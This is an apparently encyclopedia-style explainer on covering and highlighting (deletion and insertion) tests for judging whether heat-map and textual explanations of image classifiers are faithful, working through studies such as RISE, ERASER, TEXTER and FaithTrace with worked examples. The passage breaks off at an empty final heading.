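# Highlighting versus covering: two ways to test a visual explanation of an image classifier

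## What covering and highlighting do to an image

Covering and highlighting both test an explanation of an image classifier by changing the picture and running the classifier again. Covering hides the part of the picture that the explanation points to, while highlighting hides everything else.

An image classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network that takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and returns probabilities that sum to 1 across 1,000 classes, including pomeranian and tennis ball. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The probabilities don't show why the network made that prediction, and even a correct prediction may depend on an unexpected part of the picture. Petsiuk, Das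 and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road, which a network may label "car" because of the road.

An explanation of such a prediction can be a text or a heat map. A text names features. For a photograph of a bee-eater, the method in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) produced the phrase "iridescent green plumage". For a jay that the classifier misclassified as a little blue heron, it produced "glass aquarium", an object in the background. A heat map gives every pixel or patch an importance score. Both kinds of explanation pick out a part of the picture, called the mentioned region and written S. With a heat map, S consists of the highest-scoring pixels, down to some cut-off. With a text, someone first has to find what the words refer to in the picture. Human annotators did this in *Faithful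 and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024), which ran both tests on texts and called the second one highlighting.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly identifies what drove the classifier's decision. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, distinguishes it from plausibility, which is agreement with human judgement. An aquarium seems an implausible reason to label an image a heron, but it may be the reason the classifier did so. Petsiuk and colleagues use the car on the road to argue against the common practice of grading a heat map by whether its hottest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. If the network relied on the road, this practice would mark down a map that correctly showed it. Covering and highlighting instead grade a map by how the classifier responds.

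### The two drops

Let N stand for all the regions of a picture and T for any selection of them. Then v(T) is the classifier's probability for the predicted class when only the regions in T are visible and a filler, such as grey or blur, takes the place of everything else. The class stays fixed throughout: v always refers to the prediction for the untouched picture, even after another class has overtaken it. The two tests are two subtractions:

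covering drop = v(N) − v(N without S)

highlighting drop = v(N) − v(S)

A large covering drop supports the explanation, because it means the prediction depended on S. A small highlighting drop also supports it, because S alone kept the probability up.

In this example, with invented numbers, a classifier labels a photograph "kingfisher" with probability 0.90. The picture has four regions: beak, plumage, water and branch. The explanation is "long beak and blue plumage", so S is the beak and plumage. Covering S leaves the water and branch, and the probability of "kingfisher" falls to 0.20, a covering drop of 0.70. Highlighting S leaves the beak and plumage on a plain background, and the probability falls to 0.70, a highlighting drop of 0.20. The large covering drop and the small highlighting drop both favour the explanation.

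A coarser check on the same two runs is whether the top prediction changes, which is called a class flip. Suppose the covered picture's top prediction is "heron", at 0.45. S is then a necessary region, because hiding only S changes the prediction. The highlighted picture's top prediction is still "kingfisher", so S is also a sufficient region, meaning that it preserves the prediction when everything else is hidden.

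The size of a drop doesn't determine whether the prediction flips. A fall from 0.90 to 0.50 is a large drop without a flip. A fall from 0.40 to 0.38 is tiny, but the prediction flips if a rival class rises from 0.35 to 0.41. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) had this second case in mind when they proposed two scores that count pixels in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. One is the smallest number of top-ranked pixels that must be removed to change the prediction. The other is the smallest number that must be shown on a blank background to restore it.

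The covered picture and the highlighted picture share no visible pixels, and neither v(N without S) nor v(S) can be calculated from the other. If the water and the branch alone had scored 0.80 instead of 0.20, the covering drop would have shrunk to 0.10, while the highlighting drop would have stayed at 0.20. The same explanation would then have done well on the highlighting test and badly on the covering test.

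### From one region to a ranked heat map

A heat map has no edge, so S depends on where the tester cuts it off. Deletion and insertion curves get round the choice by trying one cut-off after another. Petsiuk and colleagues compute the deletion curve like this:

1. Rank the pixels by their heat-map scores and record the class probability for the untouched picture.
2. Hide the highest-ranked batch of pixels, run the classifier again and record the new probability.
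3. Go on down the ranking until nothing of the picture remains.
4. Plot the probability against the share of hidden pixels and take the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve is good, since hiding the pixels that matter should make the probability collapse early. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred picture and puts the pixels back in the same order. A large area under this curve is good, since the probability should climb early. Many heat maps are coarser than the picture. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) describes the procedure for that case, in which each cell of the map hides a square block of pixels. A map of 7 by 7 cells on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels hides blocks of 32 by 32, and a full curve takes 50 runs of the classifier.

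Suppose a heat map of the kingfisher ranks the beak first, then the plumage, the water and the branch. The table lists what remains visible at each step and the probability of "kingfisher". The last column is for hiding the regions in the opposite order, starting with the branch.

| Steps taken | Hide most important first (deletion) | Reveal most important first (insertion) | Hide least important first |
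|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | everything: 0.90 | nothing: 0.00 | everything: 0.90 |
| 1 | plumage, water, branch: 0.60 | beak: 0.40 | beak, plumage, water: 0.85 |
| 2 | water, branch: 0.20 | beak, plumage: 0.70 | beak, plumage: 0.70 |
| 3 | branch: 0.05 | beak, plumage, water: 0.85 | beak: 0.40 |
| 4 | nothing: 0.00 | everything: 0.90 | nothing: 0.00 |

With straight lines between the points, the area under the deletion curve is 0.325 and the area under the insertion curve is 0.60. The row for two steps contains the same values as the covering and highlighting tests of the text explanation, 0.20 and 0.70. Each point on a deletion curve is a covering test of the pixels ranked so far, and each point on an insertion curve is a highlighting test of them, so the area under each curve is the average score over the whole run. The average drop is therefore 0.90 − 0.325 = 0.575 for covering and 0.90 − 0.60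 = 0.30 for highlighting.

The deletion and insertion curves depend only on how the heat map ranks the pixels. Gomez and colleagues took one map, multiplied its scores by increasingly large factors and passed them through a softmax, a function that exaggerates differences but keeps the ranking. The resulting maps ranged from diffuse to tightly concentrated, but all got identical deletion and insertion scores. A good area under the curve is thus evidence that the map ranks the pixels well, but not that a pixel with twice the score matters twice as much, though a viewer may well read the colours that way.

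### Inserting first and deleting last

Deletion produces pictures that lack the top-ranked regions, while insertion produces pictures that contain only those regions. The two columns of the table share only the full picture and the empty one, so the insertion curve is not the deletion curve run backwards. Read from bottom to top, the last column contains the same pictures and probabilities as the insertion column, and the area under it is also 0.60.

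Gevaert and colleagues state the general rule that, for a picture with d pixels, revealing the k most important pixels produces the same picture as hiding the d − k least important ones. As k goes from 0 to d, revealing the most important pixels first and hiding the least important first produce the same pictures in opposite order, so their areas must agree. (Strictly, the formulas Gevaert and colleagues use average over steps 1 to d and leave out the starting picture, so the two averages differ by (v(N) − v(nothing))/d, which is negligible for a picture with tens of thousands of pixels.) By the same reasoning, revealing the least important pixels first matches hiding the most important first, so the four procedures yield only two distinct areas.

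This holds on two conditions. The first is that both tests replace hidden pixels with the same filler. The original deletion and insertion tests don't meet this condition, because Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant value for deletion but start insertion from a blurred image.

The second condition is that the tester goes through the whole ranking. Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15% of the pixels, because a heavily masked picture no longer resembles the ones on which the classifier trained. By that point, insertion has produced only pictures with at most 15% of their pixels visible, while hiding the least important pixels has left at least 85% visible, so the two tests have no pictures in common. In the kingfisher table, stopping after one step means comparing a picture that shows only the beak, at 0.40, with one that lacks only the branch, at 0.85. When stopped early, insertion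 measures how strongly a small patch supports the prediction by itself. Hiding the least important pixels measures whether the prediction survives the loss of some unimportant pixels, which is much easier to achieve.

According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies continue until they have used all the pixels, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Even at 50%, the two procedures share only one picture, the halfway one. Readers need to know where the curve ended to interpret a published insertion score.

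### Origins and other names

The covering test is the older of the two. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the class probability at each position. When the square hid a dog's face but not the ball beside it, the prediction changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". They also used the square to check their visualizations of the network's inner features. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) turned covering into a score for heat maps. The method replaces 100 small squares with random colours, most relevant first, and averages the drops in the class score. An appendix adds the reverse order, which amounts to highlighting if it continues until every square is replaced. In 2018 Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the names "deletion" and "insertion" for their pair of scores, each the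 area under a probability curve.

Research on text classifiers uses the same two drops, with words in place of pixels. *ERASER* uses "comprehensiveness" for the covering drop, which results from removing the words that an explanation selects, and "sufficiency" for the highlighting drop, which results from keeping only those words. For explanations that score every word, *ERASER* averages each drop over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. Despite its name, a lower sufficiency is better. Either drop can be negative. On reports of clinical trials, the words that a gradient-based method ranked highest had an average sufficiency of −0.138, so the model was on average more confident with only those words than with the full report.

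| Name | Used or described by | Test | Good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | *ERASER* | covering | high |
| Sufficiency | *ERASER* | highlighting | low |
| Area over the perturbation curve, most relevant first | Samek and colleagues | covering, in steps | high |
| Deletion area | Petsiuk and colleagues | covering, in steps | low |
| Insertion area | Petsiuk and colleagues | highlighting, in steps | high |
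| Average drop in deletion | Gomez and colleagues | covering | high |
| Average drop | Gomez and colleagues | highlighting | low |

When Petsiuk and colleagues first reported deletion and insertion side by side, the two scores ranked the methods in the same order. They compared four ways of making heat maps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their own method, RISE, came first, followed by LIME, Grad-CAM and a sliding window. The order was the same for two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. On ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. Its success on two masking tests is not very surprising, because it builds its map from a network's responses to thousands of randomly masked copies of the picture.

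However, different methods scored best on deletion and insertion in a 2022 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which tested six kinds of heat map for a ResNet50 that classifies birds. Grad-CAM++, a successor of Grad-CAM, had the best deletion area, 0.0161, but came fourth on insertion, with 0.21. Score-CAM had the best insertion area, 0.27.

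## The 2024 study that ran both tests on textual explanations

Deletion and insertion curves require a ranking of pixels, which a text doesn't provide. So for *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, published in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, Adam Wojciechowski, Mateusz Lango and Ondřej Dušek had annotators mark the parts of the picture that each text referred to. They compared texts from three methods. Their own method scored best on both tests, but the order of the other two differed between the tests.

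### From neurons to sentences

Wojciechowski and colleagues explain convolutional networks, whose layers consist of filters that each respond to some visual pattern. They call a filter a neuron. Its activation map records where in the picture it responded, and how strongly. The method leaves the network unchanged and builds a text in four steps:

1. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) ranks the neurons by influence, and the method keeps the top ten. LRP starts with the network's output for the predicted class and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Neuron i receives R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j, where R_j is the relevance of neuron j in the next layer and z_ij is the activation of i times the weight of its connection to j. If j has a relevance of 0.6 and its two inputs are 3 and 1, it passes 0.45 to the first and 0.15 to the second.
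2. MILAN, an automatic annotator, finds the training images that activate each neuron most strongly and writes a short phrase for the pattern they share, such as "gushes of water".
3. A grid of 3 by 3 cells over the activation map gives the neuron's position. The method lists the cells where the activation exceeds half of its maximum and merges them into phrases such as "entire top" or "lower half".
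4. GPT-4 turns the resulting list of patterns and positions into a paragraph.

For a picture the network classified as "lakeside", the text cited water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, walkways at the bottom, and "items with straight features" at the left and bottom.

The last step can make the text a less accurate description of the network. Wojciechowski and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to leave out any pattern that doesn't fit the class, such as animal heads for "dentist". If an influential neuron has an odd label, MILAN may have mislabelled it, or the classifier may rely on something odd. The instruction removes the pattern in either case. When annotators compared the texts with the lists, they found invented content in 8% of the texts and important omissions in 44%, and accepted 58% overall. When the open model Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4, 46% of the texts had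 invented content. Covering and highlighting therefore test an annotator's reading of the text, which doesn't fully match the list of neurons behind it.

*LLEXICORP* (2025) keeps the general approach and also starts from relevance propagation. It builds on a technique that illustrates a neuron with the images for which the neuron was most relevant to the prediction, whereas MILAN uses the images that activate the neuron most.

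### The classifier, the rivals and the rectangles

The classifier was a ResNet-18, the smallest network in the ResNet family, and the pictures came from the ImageNet validation set. The classifier labelled only 41.4% of that set correctly. An explanation can be faithful to a wrong prediction, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the tests, but it makes the results harder to generalise to stronger classifiers.

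The first rival, Show, Attend and Tell (SAT), is an image captioner. The second, NLX-GPT, combines a convolutional network with a language model trained on explanations written by people. Neither has any information about how the ResNet-18 reached its decision. For a picture classified as "cradle", SAT produced "A black and white photo of a guitar case", and NLX-GPT's text gave a sink and a toilet as reasons for seeing a bathroom. To run the covering test on NLX-GPT's text, an annotator would have had to look for a sink and a toilet. Sammani and Deligiannis, two of the three people behind NLX-GPT, note in *Uni-NLX* (2023) that "explanations" in this line of work does not refer to a model's underlying decision process. Beating these two rivals on faithfulness is therefore a modest achievement.

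In the covering test, annotators read a text and drew white rectangles over the parts of the picture it gave as reasons. They could draw any number of rectangles but cover no more than half of the picture. If the parts took up more than that, they covered the most important ones. The appendix includes the exact instruction for covering but none for highlighting, so it is unclear whether the same limit applied to highlighting, or whether both tests used the same region for each text.

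### What the two tests found

The table gives the share of predictions that flipped and the average probability drop for each test. It includes a third test, which switched off neurons instead of hiding pixels.

| Test and measure | Good result | SAT | NLX-GPT | Wojciechowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering: flips | high | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Covering: drop | high | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
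| Highlighting: flips | low | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Highlighting: drop | low | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Neurons off: flips | high | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Neurons off: drop | high | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

NLX-GPT does better than SAT on covering and worse on highlighting, whether measured by flips or by drops. Two tests that use different pictures can rank models differently for good reasons, but the gaps here are too small to show that this happened.

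The paper doesn't state how many pictures went through the masking tests. The six flip rates for covering and highlighting are all multiples of 0.02, so each method may have been tested on 50 pictures. This is only a guess, because the six average drops are also multiples of 0.02, which a sample of 50 wouldn't explain. The paper reports no significance test for the masking results, though it does report one for a survey in which ten people rated the new texts more convincing (3.07 out of 5) than those from SAT (2.08) and NLX-GPT (2.25).

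The models' swap in rank between the two tests could easily be chance. If there were 50 pictures, NLX-GPT led by five pictures on covering and SAT led by two on highlighting. Even if NLX-GPT flipped every picture that SAT flipped and five more, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06. The corresponding best case for SAT on highlighting gives p = 0.50.

The new method's lead over the runner-up is statistically stronger on covering than on highlighting. With 50 pictures, the lead would be 44 flips to 30 on covering and 33 to 40 on highlighting. If the two methods' results were independent, those leads would be about 3.4 and 1.6 standard errors. The new method's texts are also longer and mention more of the picture, which helps on both tests.

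The winner of the highlighting test still failed it in most cases. Highlighting the mentioned regions failed to preserve 66% of the predictions, while covering them flipped 88%. If both tests used the same pictures, then in at least 54% of them neither the mentioned region nor the rest of the picture was enough on its own to support the prediction.

If both tests used the same pictures and regions, subtracting the highlighting drop from the covering drop cancels v(N) and leaves v(S) − v(N without S), which measures how much better the mentioned region supports the prediction than the rest of the picture does. This difference is 0.46 − 0.26 = 0.20 for the new texts, −0.12 for SAT and −0.10 for NLX-GPT. The negative values mean that the parts of the picture the SAT and NLX-GPT texts did not mention supported the prediction better than the parts they mentioned.

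The flip rate of 88% is weaker evidence than it seems because this classifier changed its predictions easily. In a separate experiment on 500 pictures from ten classes, Wojciechowski and colleagues added random noise to the whole picture. The stronger of two noise settings flipped 81% of predictions, almost as many as covering the stated reasons did, even though the noise didn't target any particular reason. The two tests differed more clearly in the size of the drop, which was 0.46 for covering and an average of 0.255 for noise. Covering random rectangles of the same total area would have been a better control, but the study didn't do this.

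### Switching off neurons and explaining the covered pictures

In the third test, annotators read a text and then looked through a list of neurons with MILAN's descriptions, choosing up to five that seemed most influential. The classifier then ran without those neurons. Removing the neurons chosen with the new texts changed 66% of predictions, more than three times the rate for either rival. With the rivals' texts, removing the first neuron caused most of the small drop, and removing more added almost nothing. Wojciechowski and colleagues attribute the first neuron's effect to classes closely tied to one pattern, as "sea" is to a neuron for water.

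This comparison favours the new method by design. The method's texts paraphrase MILAN's descriptions, so an annotator can match words in the text to words in the list, which isn't possible with a caption about a guitar case. The result is still useful evidence that the neurons LRP selected influence the prediction and that a reader can recover them from the text. Switching off the chosen neurons is a covering test carried out inside the network. The study didn't include the opposite test, which would switch off everything except those neurons.

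Wojciechowski and colleagues also ran the whole pipeline again on covered pictures. On average, 78% of the neurons in the new list differed from those in the original, and the median was 90%. The rectangles may well have removed what the original neurons responded to, but covering had also usually changed the predicted class, which is where LRP starts. A new prediction would produce a different list even if many of the original neurons were still active.

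### From words to a region

The covering and highlighting scores depend on where the annotators drew their rectangles, and the texts described positions imprecisely. In the pipeline, "upper half" means the top two rows of the 3 by 3 grid and "lower half" means the bottom two, so each phrase refers to two thirds of the picture. Annotators who took "lower half" literally would have covered too little, and they could not have covered all six cells anyway, because they were limited to half the picture. When more than six cells are active, the position becomes "entire image". The text for a coral reef cited water across the entire image, which annotators could not fully cover within the limit.

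Even with more precise positions, different features can occupy the same pixels. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), which introduced the FaithTrace method, makes this objection to the 2024 study. "Snake body" and "scaly texture" lead an annotator to hide nearly the same part of the picture. If the classifier relied on the texture and ignored the shape, only the second phrase would be faithful, but both would get the same score. The paper also objects that masking favours features with a clear location. A relation between two things has no region of its own, and hiding both things removes much more than the relation.

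The same three researchers had used masks a year earlier in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025), which presented a method called TEXTER. It finds the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction and generates an artificial picture that activates them strongly. It then searches a bank of short phrases for the ones that best match this picture according to CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts in a common space. The bank holds 130 phrases per class, of which a language model wrote 100 from the class name alone and a vision-language model wrote 30 after processing the picture.

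To test the phrases, Yamauchi and colleagues replaced the annotators with CLIPSeg, a model that scores each part of a picture by how well it matches a phrase. The scores form a heat map, which makes deletion and insertion curves possible. They compared TEXTER with two alternatives: Text-To-Concept, which picks the phrases that best match the original picture, and a method that draws phrases from the bank at random. Each alternative supplied three phrases per picture. The table shows the areas under the curves for 100 pictures from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that often contain several kinds of object.

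| Network | Insertion (high is good): random | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | Deletion (low is good): random | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.4690 | 0.4756 | 0.5081 | 0.2775 | 0.2741 | 0.2462 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4822 | 0.4810 | 0.4901 | 0.2999 | 0.3080 | 0.2797 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.5077 | 0.4977 | 0.5494 | 0.3383 | 0.3380 | 0.2880 |
| ViT | 0.3839 | 0.3896 | 0.4052 | 0.2916 | 0.2922 | 0.2699 |
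| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.4319 | 0.4465 | 0.4698 | 0.3194 | 0.3276 | 0.2925 |

TEXTER has the best score in all ten comparisons. On three of the five networks, the other two methods rank in opposite orders on insertion and deletion, much as SAT and NLX-GPT did, but the margins are again tiny. On DINO ResNet-50, their deletion areas differ by 0.0003.

TEXTER's lead over randomly chosen phrases is also small, between 0.008 and 0.042 on insertion and between 0.020 and 0.050 on deletion. A small lead is expected if many phrases in the bank lead to similar masks. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their list of limitations and give "cat body" and "striped pattern" as an example of two phrases that the test may not distinguish.

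Using CLIPSeg avoids the annotators' differing interpretations and the limit of one half, but it adds another model's errors. If CLIPSeg marks a cat's whole face for "whisker spots", the curves measure the effect of the face instead of the spots. CLIPSeg also produces scores for phrases that refer to nothing visible, for which no mask can be right. In the FaithTrace experiments, for example, Text-To-Concept chose "Distinctive ribbit sound" for a picture of a bullfrog.

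Even an exact mask may not contain all the evidence the classifier used. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) examines classifiers that explain a decision through regions of the picture rather than text. In a standard vision transformer, which splits the picture into patches and lets each one draw on all the others, the evidence credited to a region depends on the whole picture. The paper's audit computes a region's evidence three times: on the full picture, with every other region removed, and with only that region removed. It fills the removed areas with the mean colour, blur or noise. If the evidence changes when the rest of the picture is removed, some of it came from outside the region.

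A milder version of this problem affects the 2024 texts, whose positions come from activation maps. A neuron deep in a convolutional network responds to a wide area around the position where its map peaks. Even if the text names the correct position, highlighting it may remove part of what activated the neuron. This could explain some of the flips under highlighting, which occurred in 66% of predictions.

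### Changing the features instead of the pixels

FaithTrace doesn't use masks. Before its final layer, a classifier has reduced the picture to a list of numbers, the feature vector z. FaithTrace estimates how z would have to change for the picture to match a phrase better, and then calculates whether this change would raise the score of the predicted class. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Fit a map h(z) = Wz + b that takes the classifier's features as close as possible to CLIP's representation of the same picture. The fitting uses 20% of ImageNet's training pictures.
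2. For a phrase t, compute the similarity s(h(z), t) between the mapped features and CLIP's representation of the phrase.
3. Find the direction in which a small change to z increases this similarity fastest, which is the gradient of s with respect to z. Scale it to length 1 and call it u.
4. Compute the directional score ∇g(z) · u, where g is the classifier's raw score for the predicted class, before its conversion into a probability.

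Suppose a classifier has two features. The raw score for "kingfisher" rises by 2 for each unit of the first feature and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. If "blue plumage" corresponds to the direction (0.8, 0.6), its directional score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0, so the phrase counts as support for the prediction. "Snake body" and "scaly texture" can now get different scores even when they share the same pixels, because they can correspond to different directions.

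The FaithTrace paper also defines its own versions of insertion and deletion. Insertion moves z along u and records how much the classifier's confidence rises. Deletion moves z the opposite way and records how much the confidence falls. The steps range from 1% to 32% of the length of z. In both tests, a larger change in confidence is better.

These two measures differ from highlighting and covering because neither leaves the classifier with only the mentioned evidence or with only the rest. In a ResNet, whose final layer is linear, a step along u raises the raw class score by the same amount that a step back lowers it. The measures differ from each other only because the paper's confidence value depends on how far the class's score is above that of the highest-scoring other class, and lies on a scale from 0 to 1.

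On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50, FaithTrace's top phrase had an average directional score of 0.060, compared with 0.031 for TEXTER's, 0.014 for Text-To-Concept's and −0.041 for a random phrase. The score was negative for 3.6% of FaithTrace's phrases and 25.4% of TEXTER's. But FaithTrace selects phrases by this score, so it was guaranteed to rank first. The insertion and deletion measures are a somewhat more independent check because they use larger steps, and FaithTrace scored best on both for all five networks.

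A positive deletion value means little by itself, because random phrases also had positive values on all five networks. On four of those networks, the random phrases had negative insertion values, so moving in either direction reduced the confidence on average.

The directional score and masking can also rank methods differently. On DINO ViT-S/8, TEXTER beat Text-To-Concept on both CLIPSeg curves, but its top phrase had an average directional score of −0.008, compared with 0.003 for Text-To-Concept. The two experiments used different images, so this doesn't show which test was wrong.

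The method assumes that a linear map can translate between the classifier's features and CLIP's, and that CLIP represents fine distinctions such as shape and texture correctly. It also assumes that moving features along u adds the named feature and little else. To support this last assumption, the paper shows a few pictures generated from shifted features. Shifting toward "vibrant blue plumage", for example, made blue and feather-like structures more prominent. The paper doesn't measure how often the shift adds something else.

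The directional score also doesn't require the picture to contain the feature. It estimates what would happen if the picture matched the phrase better, whereas covering tests what happens when evidence in the picture is removed. If the network associates a bird class with orange plumage, a shift towards "orange plumage" could raise that class's score even when the bird in the picture has its back to the camera and shows no orange. Since the language model wrote most of the phrases from the class name alone, some are likely to name features that the picture doesn't show.

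One of the paper's examples would suit both kinds of test. A classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, and FaithTrace gave the phrase "wetland habitat" as the explanation. The paper points out that most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, which makes the explanation credible. Covering the background of the jay picture would test directly whether the prediction depended on it.

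## The case for covering

Covering directly tests whether a prediction depended on the evidence an explanation cites, because it shows what the classifier does without that evidence. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, covered objects in a picture that the network GoogLeNet labels "chocolate sauce". The picture contains a spoon on a plate and a jar full of sauce. Hiding the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than hiding the jar did, although most people would probably give the jar as the reason for the label. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that this is because ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which appeared to be true of the ones they checked.

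Covering the spoon leaves the plate, the jar and everything else in the photograph unchanged, so the result shows whether GoogLeNet still assigns the label when only that piece of evidence is missing. Highlighting the spoon would show whether GoogLeNet assigns the label to a spoon on an empty background, which is a different decision from the one it made about the photograph.

### Staying close to the real picture

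Another argument for covering is that it produces pictures more like real photographs. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) makes this argument in an appendix, under the words "Deletion is preferable". Most of either score comes from the first few steps, when the deletion image is still close to the original and the insertion image is still almost entirely black. Black is an arbitrary choice and very unlike any real photograph, so it probably affects the insertion score in ways unrelated to the explanation.

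Novello and colleagues didn't test this argument in an experiment. They also had something to gain from it, since their own heat-map method did better on deletion, while RISE had the best insertion scores.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, later measured how unfamiliar the test pictures were to a ResNet-50. At each step they used the network's internal features to compute how far the altered picture was from the nearest ordinary picture. Deletion accumulated 80% of the area under its curve while the pictures were still similar to ordinary ones, whereas insertion accumulated 80% on pictures that were not. The deletion figure partly follows from the shape of the curve, because a curve that starts high and falls quickly collects most of its area early. Even so, it supports the claim that the early, realistic pictures largely determine the deletion score.

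The same paper also contains strong evidence against deletion. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 heat-map methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and the deletion ranking changed greatly with the filler. The insertion ranking was much steadier. Picard and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar starting picture, since the best insertion scores go to maps that make the picture recognisable in the fewest steps, whatever the filler. If they are right, the steadiness is not evidence that insertion measures faithfulness better. But a deletion ranking that rests on a single filler remains doubtful.

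Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, take the opposite view of which test produces more natural pictures. They start insertion from a blurred picture, which they argue keeps the test pictures closer to natural ones and reduces adversarial effects. However, their deletion test also uses blur, replacing 1.8% of the pixels at a time. After one step, 98.2% of the picture is still intact in deletion but blurred in insertion. Their argument is a good reason to prefer blur to black, but not to prefer insertion to deletion.

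Covering has this advantage only when the mentioned region is small. A spoon takes up little of the picture, so hiding it leaves a nearly complete photograph. If the mentioned region is half of the picture, covering and highlighting both leave half visible, and neither result is obviously closer to a real photograph.

### Other reasons for choosing covering

*EvalAttAI* (2023) describes deletion as the most widely used test of a heat map's faithfulness. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) study segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of to the whole picture. They rely mainly on deletion, replacing the top-scoring 20% of pixels within the target object with a mean value and measuring the drop. They report insertion only as a "complementary diagnostic" because it tended to favour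 broad maps.

This choice suits their own method, which combines a gradient-based map with a map of the drops caused by covering each cell of a grid. Used alone, the map of drops scored best on deletion, as expected of a map made by covering. On insertion, a simpler gradient method scored best on both datasets.

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives another reason for covering, which applies to methods that search for a region. Removing the evidence for a class generally took fewer pixels than preserving it, so searching for a region to hide produced sparser and more detailed explanations. But Dabkowski and Gal's *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) includes a picture of several seals where the opposite happened. Part of one seal's face was enough for a confidence of over 90%, while the region whose removal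 destroyed the prediction was much larger because it had to include all the seals. A sparser explanation may also be easier to read without being more faithful.

### What a drop shows

Suppose a classifier gives "chocolate sauce" a probability of 0.80 for the full picture and 0.30 with the spoon covered (these numbers are invented). The drop of 0.50 doesn't yet show that the spoon mattered, because almost any patch on a photograph can disturb a classifier. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) altered randomly chosen pixels scattered across pictures, and a ResNet and a vision transformer changed their predictions even though most of the content was still visible.

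The tester therefore needs control boxes of the same size and shape as the spoon's box, covered with the same filler but placed elsewhere in the picture. If 19 control boxes produce drops between 0.01 and 0.12, the spoon's drop is the largest of 20, which would happen one time in 20 if the spoon's box were no different from a random one. The tester can then reasonably conclude that the content of the spoon's box influenced the score in this picture. Covering the jar is a stricter control, because many random boxes would contain only background, and hiding any object might matter more than hiding background.

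Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, build such comparisons into a score called SaCo, which uses covering alone. They object that an ordinary deletion curve hides the lowest-ranked pixels only after everything else has gone, so it never shows what those pixels do in an otherwise intact picture. SaCo works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their heat-map scores and divide them into groups of equal size.
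2. Cover each group separately with the picture's mean value, and record the drop.
3. For every pair of groups, take the difference between their total heat-map scores. Add it if the group with the higher score produced at least as large a drop, and subtract it otherwise.
4. Divide the result by the sum of all the differences, which gives a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose three groups have heat-map totals of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and covering them produces drops of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.10. The first group produces a larger drop than either of the others, as its total predicts, so the differences between their totals, 0.3 and 0.5, are added. The second group has a higher total than the third but produces a smaller drop, so their difference, 0.2, is subtracted. The score is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. Unlike the deletion area, SaCo depends on the size of the heat-map scores as well as their order. Wu and colleagues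 report that it distinguishes real heat maps from random ones, which common measures sometimes fail to do.

Some heat maps do no better than random regions because of the classifier's task. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports that several heat-map methods beat a random baseline when the classifier recognises objects, but not when it detects AI-generated images. The paper explains that the evidence for detection is a texture spread over the picture, not a compact object.

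A covering result can also contradict an explanation. For a picture of a truck, another heat-map method had highlighted the back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi hid the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. The bumper may have counted slightly against the label, or the filler may have added something truck-like. Either way, the result does not support the claim that the bumper was evidence for "truck".

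Even when the drop is large, covering can't separate properties that share the same pixels, such as the spoon's colour and shape or, as before, "snake body" and "scaly texture". A tester would have to change one property at a time, for instance by recolouring the spoon without altering its outline. The drop also applies to only one picture. Showing that GoogLeNet generally relies on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce would require the same test on many pictures.

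A drop also doesn't show that the region would be enough alone. Fong and Vedaldi list the spoon among the "minimally sufficient parts" of their pictures, but they found it by searching for a region to hide, not by showing the network the spoon by itself. The network might well label a lone spoon "ladle". The result shows that the spoon contributed to the prediction alongside the rest of the picture.

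### Backup evidence

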